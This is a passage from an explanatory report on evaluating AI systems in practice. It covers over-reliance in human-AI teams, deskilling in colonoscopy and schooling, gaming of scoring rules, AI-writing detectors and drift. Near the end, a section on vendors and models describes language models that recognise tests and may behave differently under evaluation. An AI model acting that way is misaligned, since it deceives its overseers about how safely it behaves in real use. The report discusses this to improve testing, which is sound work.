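A person over-relies if their γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, which is 67% here. Stone's is 90%. Someone who follows the AI in 270 disagreements, as Stone does, can get at most 862 answers right, by following it on all 200 sharp images and only 70 blurred ones. Stone is 50 answers short of the ideal. Following the AI too often accounts for 28 of these (890 − 862), called the reliance loss, and following it on the wrong images accounts for the other 22 (862 − 840), called the discrimination loss. Reed's reliance level matches the ideal, so Reed's whole shortfall of 66 is discrimination loss. Urging Reed to trust the AI more or less would not address this, because Reed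 needs to learn that it is bad at blurred images.

The method requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, and it is harder to apply when cases are complicated. No two patient histories are the same, so an evaluator has to group similar ones to estimate whether the person or the AI is usually right. If the groups are so small that each holds a single case, the "ideal" again relies on hindsight.

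Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments and explained the results differently. In one experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of about their own ability. The teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone, and the original researchers suspected that over-reliance had kept the AI's explanations from helping further. The reanalysis found some over-reliance, but it reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved on it, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance, however well people used the advice.

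### What the experiments add up to

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in a meta-analysis. They measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the result depended on which was stronger. Adding AI to a stronger human improved on the human's performance alone (+0.46), while adding a human to a stronger AI reduced performance compared with the AI alone (−0.54). Teams also tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss relative to the better of the two alone.

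The loss has since reappeared with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report an update with almost entirely new studies:

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effects analysed | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

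The figure of −0.35 has a 95% interval from −0.52 to −0.18, but it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. It is probably a little too negative, because taking the higher of two measured averages tends to overstate how good the better one is, especially in small experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each step. The effects also varied enormously between experiments, so a hospital can't predict its own results from the average.

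Which row matters depends on the alternative to people and AI working together. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, the choice is between doctors with and without AI, and the evidence favours doctors with AI. If the system could work alone, the last row suggests that adding a person may make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory.

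### Patients, students and doctors with a language model

The largest gap between how well models perform alone and how well people perform with them comes from a randomised study led by Bean. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the study tested 1,298 members of the public on a set of medical scenarios. The language models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used other sources.

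A model that knows more medicine would barely help, since a score of 94.9% leaves about 5 points for improvement. Much of the loss probably occurs in the conversation. Somebody with chest pain may leave out the detail that would settle the diagnosis because they don't know it matters. Doctors deal with this by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A newer model could therefore do much better by asking good questions, but a test that gives the model a complete written case can't measure whether it asks them.

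People with some training seem to get more out of the same kind of tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised study of 68 students, those with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

Qualified doctors gained almost nothing from using GPT-4 in a trial by Goh and co-authors, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis his search found. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On these cases, the doctors relied on the model too little, since they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Nobody measured why, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted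 their first impression. The students had less knowledge of their own to weigh against the model's answers, which would explain why they gained so much more, but the two trials also used different cases and models.

### Judges and caseworkers who kept their old habits

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases there found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. The changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial both rose. An evaluation of only the first months would have overestimated the law's effect.

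Alex Albright's 2019 study of the same law found that judges were more likely to override the recommended leniency for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. So a state that checks a score for bias before buying it still has to check the decisions judges make with it.

In a Swiss pilot, caseworkers kept full discretion over where to send jobseekers and largely disregarded the employment programmes a tool suggested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that front-line staff who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. Whether the caseworkers relied on the tool too little depends on whether its suggestions were better than their own choices, and a trial in which hardly anyone follows the advice can't show whether they were.

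### Colonoscopy after months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and co-authors compared the unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

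This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The second group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but that should have raised the rate. Zhou is more concerned that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and that patients may not have been chosen at random for unaided examinations once the AI was available. The study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, but these are rare enough that it could easily have missed a difference.

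A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
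|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be a temporary drop in attention that ends once doctors stop using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results, and so their own skills didn't decline. The Norwegian results don't rule out a real decline, however, because the interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points.

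Studies elsewhere are also reassuring about unaided detection. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study, found better quality in the later work of trainees who had learned with AI. In Japan, Okumura and co-authors found that doctors' unaided detection held up over three years. But a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the rate of invasive cancer found was more than twice as high in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. Because the study was observational, the gap may instead reflect differences between the patients. In either case, a hospital that tracks only the share of patients with an adenoma would miss the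 gap in cancer detection.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, and the evidence for a temporary one rests mostly on a single study.

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomised help from GPT-4 among nearly a thousand high school students. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* places the experiment in about fifty classes at a large Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chat interface ("GPT Base"), some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions ("GPT Tutor"), and some without AI. Then everyone took an exam unaided. Compared with the classes without AI, the scores changed as follows:

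| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +13.7 points | −5.4 points |
| GPT Tutor | +36.1 points | −0.4 points |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and lowered exam grades by 17%. A school that judged the two tools by practice results would have been happy to buy either. Bastani and colleagues report that students used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, as a "crutch".

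The standard error of the exam effect implies a 95% interval from about −10 to −1 points, so the harm could be small. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that students took the exam minutes after the practice. The result shows that they had learned less in that session, but it is weak evidence of how much they would remember in a month.

Later studies conflict on the direction of the effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was later removed. Those who had been given the assistant did worse on the unaided problems and were less persistent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the harm across this team's trials was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. It also cites an experiment with 120 people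 in which chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On unaided tests, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

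The findings are easier to reconcile if the harm comes from skipping the work. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time, and the groups spent it almost equally, so AI could not shorten anyone's studying. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework scores rose and exam scores fell after they adopted AI. Contractor and Reyes note that the exam losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did equally well. In their own experiment, students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week. This is weak evidence, because the students chose to use AI this way and there were only about seven of them. The randomised contrast between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is better evidence that the way a tool helps makes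 a difference.

### What to record

**Unaided performance over time** has to be measured on work done without the tool. A hospital could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and track the detection rate on those days from month to month. Ideally, it would also track a similar hospital that has no AI, since detection rates can drift for other reasons. By the sample-size formula for trials, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 840 examinations per period. A hospital can collect that many, but a single doctor can't do so quickly, so checking individual skill requires a standard set of cases, such as recorded examinations in which the growths are already known.

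**Override rates** mean little until somebody checks whether the overrides were right. Suppose a system makes 500 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 440 are right, and two caseworkers each override 50 of them, a rate of 10%. The first caseworker corrects 40 of the system's 60 errors but introduces 10 new ones, ending up with 440 + 40 − 10 = 470 correct decisions. The second corrects 10 errors and introduces 40, ending up with 410.

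Even a very high override rate can be reasonable. According to Sánchez, about 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about 88% of the time but would also dismiss the alerts for every patient with sepsis whom the model had found. As with the X-rays, evaluators should look for kinds of case in which overrides usually help or usually hurt, because a single override that turned out badly may still have been the best choice. Sánchez proposes disagreement rates and tests of unaided skill as safety indicators, but says they still need validation.

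**Time and workload** are often the main reason to buy a system. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but in Norway, doctors took longer over examinations while using AI. Evaluators should time the work, because people's impressions are unreliable. In a 2025 study cited by Contractor and Reyes, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

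Evaluators need to test deliberately **how people perform when the system fails**, since serious errors may be too rare to study in daily work. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestions were right and 19.8% when they were wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

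An overall average would hide this drop. If 5% of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would still be right about 77% of the time (0.95 × 79.7 + 0.05 × 19.8). In the experiment, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, many more than in practice, and no patient's health was at stake. Radiologists in a real clinic have more to lose from a mistake but less reason to expect a wrong suggestion, so the percentages may differ there.

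A missing alert can be as harmful as a wrong one. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at the same mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. Tests of how a system fails should include both missing and wrong alerts.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In another trial Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors assessed skin conditions with a model without being warned that it was sometimes wrong, and both their accuracy and their false reliance increased. Whether explanations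 can correct this reliance depends on what makes an explanation good.

### If the tool is always available

One reply to worries about lost skills is that they hardly matter if the tool is always there. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. The reply has some force, and the colonoscopy figures allow a rough calculation. Let g be the number of percentage points by which AI raises detection when it is on, compared with a doctor who has never used it, and l the number by which past use lowers detection when it is off. If the AI is unavailable for a share u of examinations, introducing it raises average detection as long as

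g × (1 − u) > l × u, or u < g / (g + l)

Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, so we can take g to be 8 percentage points. With the Polish estimate of 6 for l, the AI would have to be unavailable for more than 57% of examinations before patients were worse off on average, which is far more than occasional power cuts would cause.

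But g may be too high. Budzyń and co-authors raise the possibility that the doctors in some of those trials had already become worse at working unaided, which would make AI look better by comparison. In the extreme case where this accounts for 6 of the 8 points, g is 2 and the limit falls to 25%. A centre that uses AI for half its patients would then do harm. The calculation also counts every adenoma equally, which appears to be a mistake given the Japanese cancer figures.

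A more serious problem is that a tool can be available but wrong. Staff notice an outage and can postpone examinations or call a colleague, but they will notice a cancer that the AI has failed to mark only if they can still find it themselves. Bastani and colleagues make the same point about students, who will later have to check the output of fallible systems. Calculator users lose little by being unable to check the results, because a calculator is almost never wrong.

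The reply is therefore strongest for systems that work well without a person. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease on its own, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Those figures don't depend on whether anyone at the site can still read a retinal image. The reply is weakest where an organisation keeps people in the process to catch the system's mistakes, because their skill is then part of the safety case and has to be maintained.

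If AI really adds 8 percentage points to the adenoma detection rate, a hospital that switches it off for a random tenth of examinations will find an adenoma in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. But its doctors will get regular practice without AI, and the hospital will get the unaided results it needs to see whether they are losing their skill.

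## How those who are measured respond

People scored by AI systems adapt to them, as do the doctors and caseworkers who use them. Someone applying for a loan or a university place can change what they put on the form to get a better result, whereas a tumour's appearance on a scan doesn't depend on how it is scored. Strategic adaptation, meaning a change of behaviour to get a better score or decision, can invalidate a metric that was valid when developers tested it.

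In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the broader version now known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law is the related claim that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

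### Four ways a target can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is used as a target: selection on noise, extremes outside the range studied, broken causal links, and deliberate gaming. Only the last requires anyone to work against the target's purpose.

Selection on noise happens because every inexact metric contains some luck, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest. Imagine a ministry that gives awards to the schools with the largest gains in test results. If the real differences between schools have variance V and luck has variance E, and both follow a bell curve, a school's expected real advantage is

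observed advantage × V / (V + E)

If V and E are equal, a school that gained 10 points more than average is really about 5 points better. A longer test would reduce E but not remove it.

Rewarding extreme scores can backfire because a pattern may hold only within the range that somebody has studied. Among hospitals whose surgical patients stay four to eight days, shorter stays might go with better care. But a health ministry that rewards the hospital with the shortest stays could pick one that sends patients home before they can walk.

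A causal link can break when an authority acts on the metric directly. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A city that gives every family 100 books will raise the number of books, but it may do little for children's marks if the link comes mainly from parents who love reading.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home. Parents would deliberately game this rule by buying books that nobody reads. Real programmes have had the same problem. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

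How much harm a target does depends partly on how wrong the metric can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric higher becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the size of the error depends on the goal itself. An examiner may misjudge an essay by a few marks, while a forged certificate can misstate an applicant's ability by any amount. The best applications therefore deserve the closest check where forgery is possible.

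### Targets that worked

Targets can work despite Goodhart's law. All four UK countries told their ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only England built the target into public star ratings, and the head of a failing service could lose their job as a result. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only England met the target and that the other countries missed it by wide margins.

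England's ambulance response figures could reflect faster responses, manipulated records or both. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* points out that when reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell real success from gaming. LSE's *improving public services ambitious targets tough sanctions for failure* lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, whereas Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* treats them as a prime example of a bad target. The criticism has merit, because a service could improve its figures by starting the clock later or classing fewer calls as urgent.

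Public Finance rates the improvement in hospital waiting times more highly. The number of people waiting more than nine months for admission fell from 175,000 in 1997 to 223 in 2004. Relabelling alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large, because patients know how long they have waited.

New York State has published death rates after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and surgeon, since 1989. By 1992 it had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. But Bevan and Hamblin cite research showing that such reports give surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. To judge whether care had improved, an evaluator would have to follow the very ill patients who never had surgery as well as those who did.

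### A game between a designer and applicants

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game with two moves. First, the designer publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features x. Each person then chooses new features Δ(x), at a cost c. The payoffs are

designer: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

applicant: f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features. An applicant changes whenever acceptance is worth more than it costs to reach. A good designer anticipates this and chooses the rule that will work best after everyone has responded.

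Take a bursary worth 5 units, intended for applicants with a score of at least 60. Adding a point costs 0.5, perhaps for coaching in how to fill in the form, and teaches the applicant nothing else. Ten extra points cost exactly 5, so everyone from 50 up can afford to qualify (an applicant at 50 just breaks even). If the designer raises the cut-off to 70, only applicants with a real score of 60 or more will find it worthwhile. With 1,000 applicants spread evenly between 0 and 100, the results are:

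| | Cut-off 60, nobody adapts | Cut-off 60, applicants adapt | Cut-off 70, applicants adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursaries awarded | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Bursaries for real scores below 60 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total cost of adding points | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Share of that cost paid by deserving applicants | – | 0% | 100% |

The higher cut-off selects exactly the right people, but applicants waste as much effort as before, and now it is the deserving applicants who waste it. Someone with a real score of 60 puts in effort worth the full value of the bursary to get it.

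In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli and co-authors define the social burden as the average cost that deserving people must incur to be accepted. In the example, it rises from 0 to 250/400, or about 0.6 units per person. They prove that when a designer makes a rule stricter to counter gaming, any gain for the institution comes with an increase in this burden. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

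The problem is worse when some applicants can add points more easily than others. If some have tutors who can add points for 0.25 each, they can add up to 20 points instead of 10. A cut-off of 70 then admits tutored applicants with real scores as low as 50, while a cut-off of 80 requires a real score of 70 from those without a tutor, so no single cut-off selects the right people from both groups. If deserving applicants find it easier to add points than others do, however, their effort is a useful signal, and Björkegren and colleagues show in simulations that manipulation can then improve predictions.

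Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best rule when, as with the bursary, the cost of changing depends only on one value for the starting point and one for the destination. They also prove that with arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this difficulty extends to finding a rule that is merely better than those close to it. A designer with hundreds of features will therefore have to settle for a decent rule.

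### Gaming and real improvement

The designer's payoff in this game depends on applicants' original features, so any change to them counts as gaming. That is right for someone who buys books and doesn't read them, but wrong for a student who gains ten points by learning algebra. Similarly, a borrower becomes a safer customer by paying off a debt, but not by moving it into a cousin's name.

Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), ask which rules make real improvement the best choice. In a simplified version of their problem, an hour of study adds 3 marks to a student's exam and 3 to their homework. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 5 marks to the exam only, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework only. If the school counts only the exam, cheating raises the grade most. If it weights exam and homework equally, an hour of study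 adds 3 marks to the overall grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 2.5, so studying is the best choice. The same is true for any exam weight between 40% and 60%.

If cheating and copying each added 7 marks an hour, one of them would always earn at least 3.5 after weighting, and no choice of weights could make studying the best option. The school would have to supervise exams better. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever some rule that rewards higher marks can encourage studying, a weighted sum can too, so schools don't need a more complicated formula to encourage it.

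An evaluator can find out which kind of change has occurred by checking a second measure that the rule does not use. For example, students will also do better on a new algebra test that earns them nothing if they have learned algebra, but not if they have only memorised last year's answers.

### A scoring experiment in Kenya

Most research on gaming is theoretical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a manipulation-resistant rule on 1,557 smartphone owners enrolled in Nairobi. The experiment imitated digital credit apps, which decide on small loans by analysing how people use their phones. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as a high income.

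The researchers first recorded ordinary phone use. To learn how hard each behaviour is to change, they then paid people to change one randomly chosen behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

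With these estimates, the researchers could predict how people would respond to any rule. In simplified form,

behaviour under the rule = usual behaviour + weight in the rule / cost of changing

A standard method chooses the weights that best predict income from people's usual behaviour, while the manipulation-resistant method chooses those that will predict best after people have responded to them. The standard rule for income deducted 0.40 shillings per text sent, while the resistant rule deducted only 0.11. The reward for an outgoing call, which is harder to fake, fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 shillings.

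In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic. The researchers randomised which rule people faced and whether they saw the formula. The table shows the typical error in payments (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics:

| | Standard rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
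| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A test on ordinary behaviour would have favoured the standard rule over the resistant one, but the standard rule did worse once people knew the formula. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while disclosing the resistant rule raised its error by 11%. An organisation that moved from the secret standard rule to the disclosed resistant one would see error rise by 9%. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all characteristics (p = 0.02) but not for income alone (p = 0.50).

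The experiment gives convincing evidence of the relative damage from gaming, but less convincing evidence of the value of phone data. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been about as accurate for income. The resistant rule also depends on up-to-date cost estimates, which would change if a new tariff included free texts.

Björkegren and colleagues compare their manipulation-resistant method with two common remedies for gaming. Dropping every feature that is easy to manipulate also discards useful information. Retraining the model after each round of gaming can fail altogether. In a simulation they designed to show large effects, the retrained rule alternated between two versions with squared errors of about 4,200 and 1,500, compared with about 7 for their method. Gaming is only one way that predictions can change the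 data a model later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys this wider problem.

### Essays and AI-writing detectors

Many teachers now run essays through software that estimates whether an AI wrote them. Students respond to this software, which changes what a positive result means.

If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will produce 80 correct accusations and 18 false ones, so 18% of the accused are innocent. Suppose the students who use AI then learn to paraphrase its output, and the detector catches only 20% of their essays. Its false alarm rate hasn't changed, so it still flags 18 honest essays but now only 20 dishonest ones, and nearly half the accused are innocent. A school that considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed cheat should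 act only when it is at least 90% sure, and a flag from this detector was only 82% likely to be correct even before the students adapted.

At a false-flag rate of 2%, an honest student who submits 40 essays would have a 55% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.98^40) if the errors were independent. But the errors cluster on certain writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made hardly any mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged predictable wording, which is also common among people with a limited vocabulary.

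The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the foreign students' word choice sound more native, and the share of flagged essays fell to 12%. An honest student could thus avoid suspicion by using the tool that the detector was supposed to catch. Detectors and language models have changed greatly since 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. But honest students, like the deserving bursary applicants, still have reason to put effort into proving what is already true, by saving drafts, recording their screens or rewriting sentences that sound too smooth.

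An AI detector's result is weak grounds for punishing a student, so a school should look for independent evidence, such as whether the student can explain the essay in conversation. The school could also set part of the work in class, where students have less opportunity to use AI unnoticed.

### Vendors and models that respond to tests

Companies have similar incentives when customers compare AI products by benchmark scores. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes three ways a score loses its meaning: developers train on public data that contains the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. The paper does not measure the size of the effect, but simple arithmetic shows that it can be large.

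A model that can solve 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark will score 79% on it (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70). Reporting only the best result can inflate a score even when no questions have leaked. If a company tests 20 versions of a model on 400 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80%, the best will score about 84% by luck, provided their scores vary independently.

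Buyers can protect themselves by testing systems on questions the vendor has never seen, ideally drawn from the buyers' own work. But each use reveals something about the questions, so even a private test becomes less reliable if vendors see the results many times.

Some language models can recognise a test, which further complicates testing. In an investigation that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, some models wrote that they were being tested. Such a remark does not prove that a model would behave differently outside a test, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

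But if a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, a better test result may be only weak evidence of safer behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 20% of the test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of 8.2%. If its successor behaves identically but recognises 80%, they will measure 2.8%. The successor looks about three times as safe, though both models break the rule equally often in real use.

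A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, much as a restaurant may clean its kitchen more thoroughly before an announced inspection. This affects tests of ability less, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can, unless it memorised the answer. A test of conduct predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, and can compare cases in which a model mentions testing with those in which it does not. That comparison is imperfect, because the cases that look artificial probably differ in other ways too.

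### Keeping the rule secret

Hiding the rule is the obvious defence against gaming, and it worked quite well in Kenya. When the formula was secret, the standard rule's error was only 3% higher than under ordinary behaviour. Participants were bad at guessing what the rule rewarded, and Björkegren and colleagues estimate that 61% of the changes in behaviour went in the opposite direction. When people could see the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though most of the individual estimates were imprecise.

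Those participants had only a week per challenge, however, and the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced the secret version for the same characteristic. Real applicants have more time, and Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. A lender that relies on secrecy may not notice the leak until it has lost money. One fraudster spent several months studying a digital lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

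Secrecy also harms the people the system scores. An applicant who doesn't know which features count cannot spot a mistake in them, and a borrower who wants to become less risky doesn't know where to start. Leaks also rarely reach everyone. If only well-connected families learn how the bursary committee awards points, their children will qualify by inflating a true score of 50, while the committee turns down an applicant with an honest 59. Full disclosure would at least have given both the same chance to game the scoring.

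Designers can also disclose part of a rule. Exam boards publish the syllabus and hide the questions, so the best way to prepare is usually to learn the subject. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that when people have partial knowledge of the rule, finding the best choice of what to reveal can be computationally intractable. As with exams, a workable rule of thumb may be to publish criteria that people can meet only by really improving, and to hide details that are useful only for gaming.

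By that standard, hiding the questions in an AI benchmark is easy to justify, because no one loses a loan or a benefit over a question they could not see. Hiding the criteria for a benefit is much harder to defend, especially where the law requires an explanation. In the Kenyan results, disclosing the criteria increases error by about 9%, provided the designer also switches to a rule that resists manipulation. The payments were around $4 a week, and people will try harder to manipulate the rule when a year's income is at stake.

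## Whether a metric keeps its meaning over time

Even if nobody games a metric, a score that was valid at launch can become misleading when the population ages, an infection spreads, or a software company replaces a model. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. It can have outside causes, but the system can also cause it when people act on its predictions.

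### Three kinds of drift

**The mix of cases can change** even though people with the same features run the same risk as before. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of an ageing population. A hospital model trained on few patients over 90 may predict their risk poorly, so its accuracy falls as they become more common. The hospital can detect the change in its patients without waiting for outcomes, by comparing this month's ages, diagnoses and test results with those in the training data. It can also train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If that model's AUC is close to 0.5, the mix has hardly changed.

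**The outcome can become more or less common** while ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. Suppose an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, catches 60% of patients who have it and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 7% of patients have sepsis, nurses get about two false alarms for each true one. If 2% have it, they get about eight. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, so a hospital that tracks only those would miss the change. It can estimate how common sepsis is from the share of patients flagged:

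share with sepsis = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If the alarm's sensitivity and false alarm rate (here 10%) have not changed, a fall in the share of patients flagged from 13.5% to 11% means that the share with sepsis has fallen from 7% to 2%.

**The link between features and outcomes can change**, so the same features indicate a different risk. A school's dropout model might treat absence as a warning sign. If the school lets older pupils study at home on Fridays, many of them will be absent more often without being more likely to drop out. To detect this, the school has to compare predicted with actual dropout among pupils with similar records. The AUC alone is not enough because it measures only how well the model ranks pupils, and the ranking stays the same if everyone's risk doubles.

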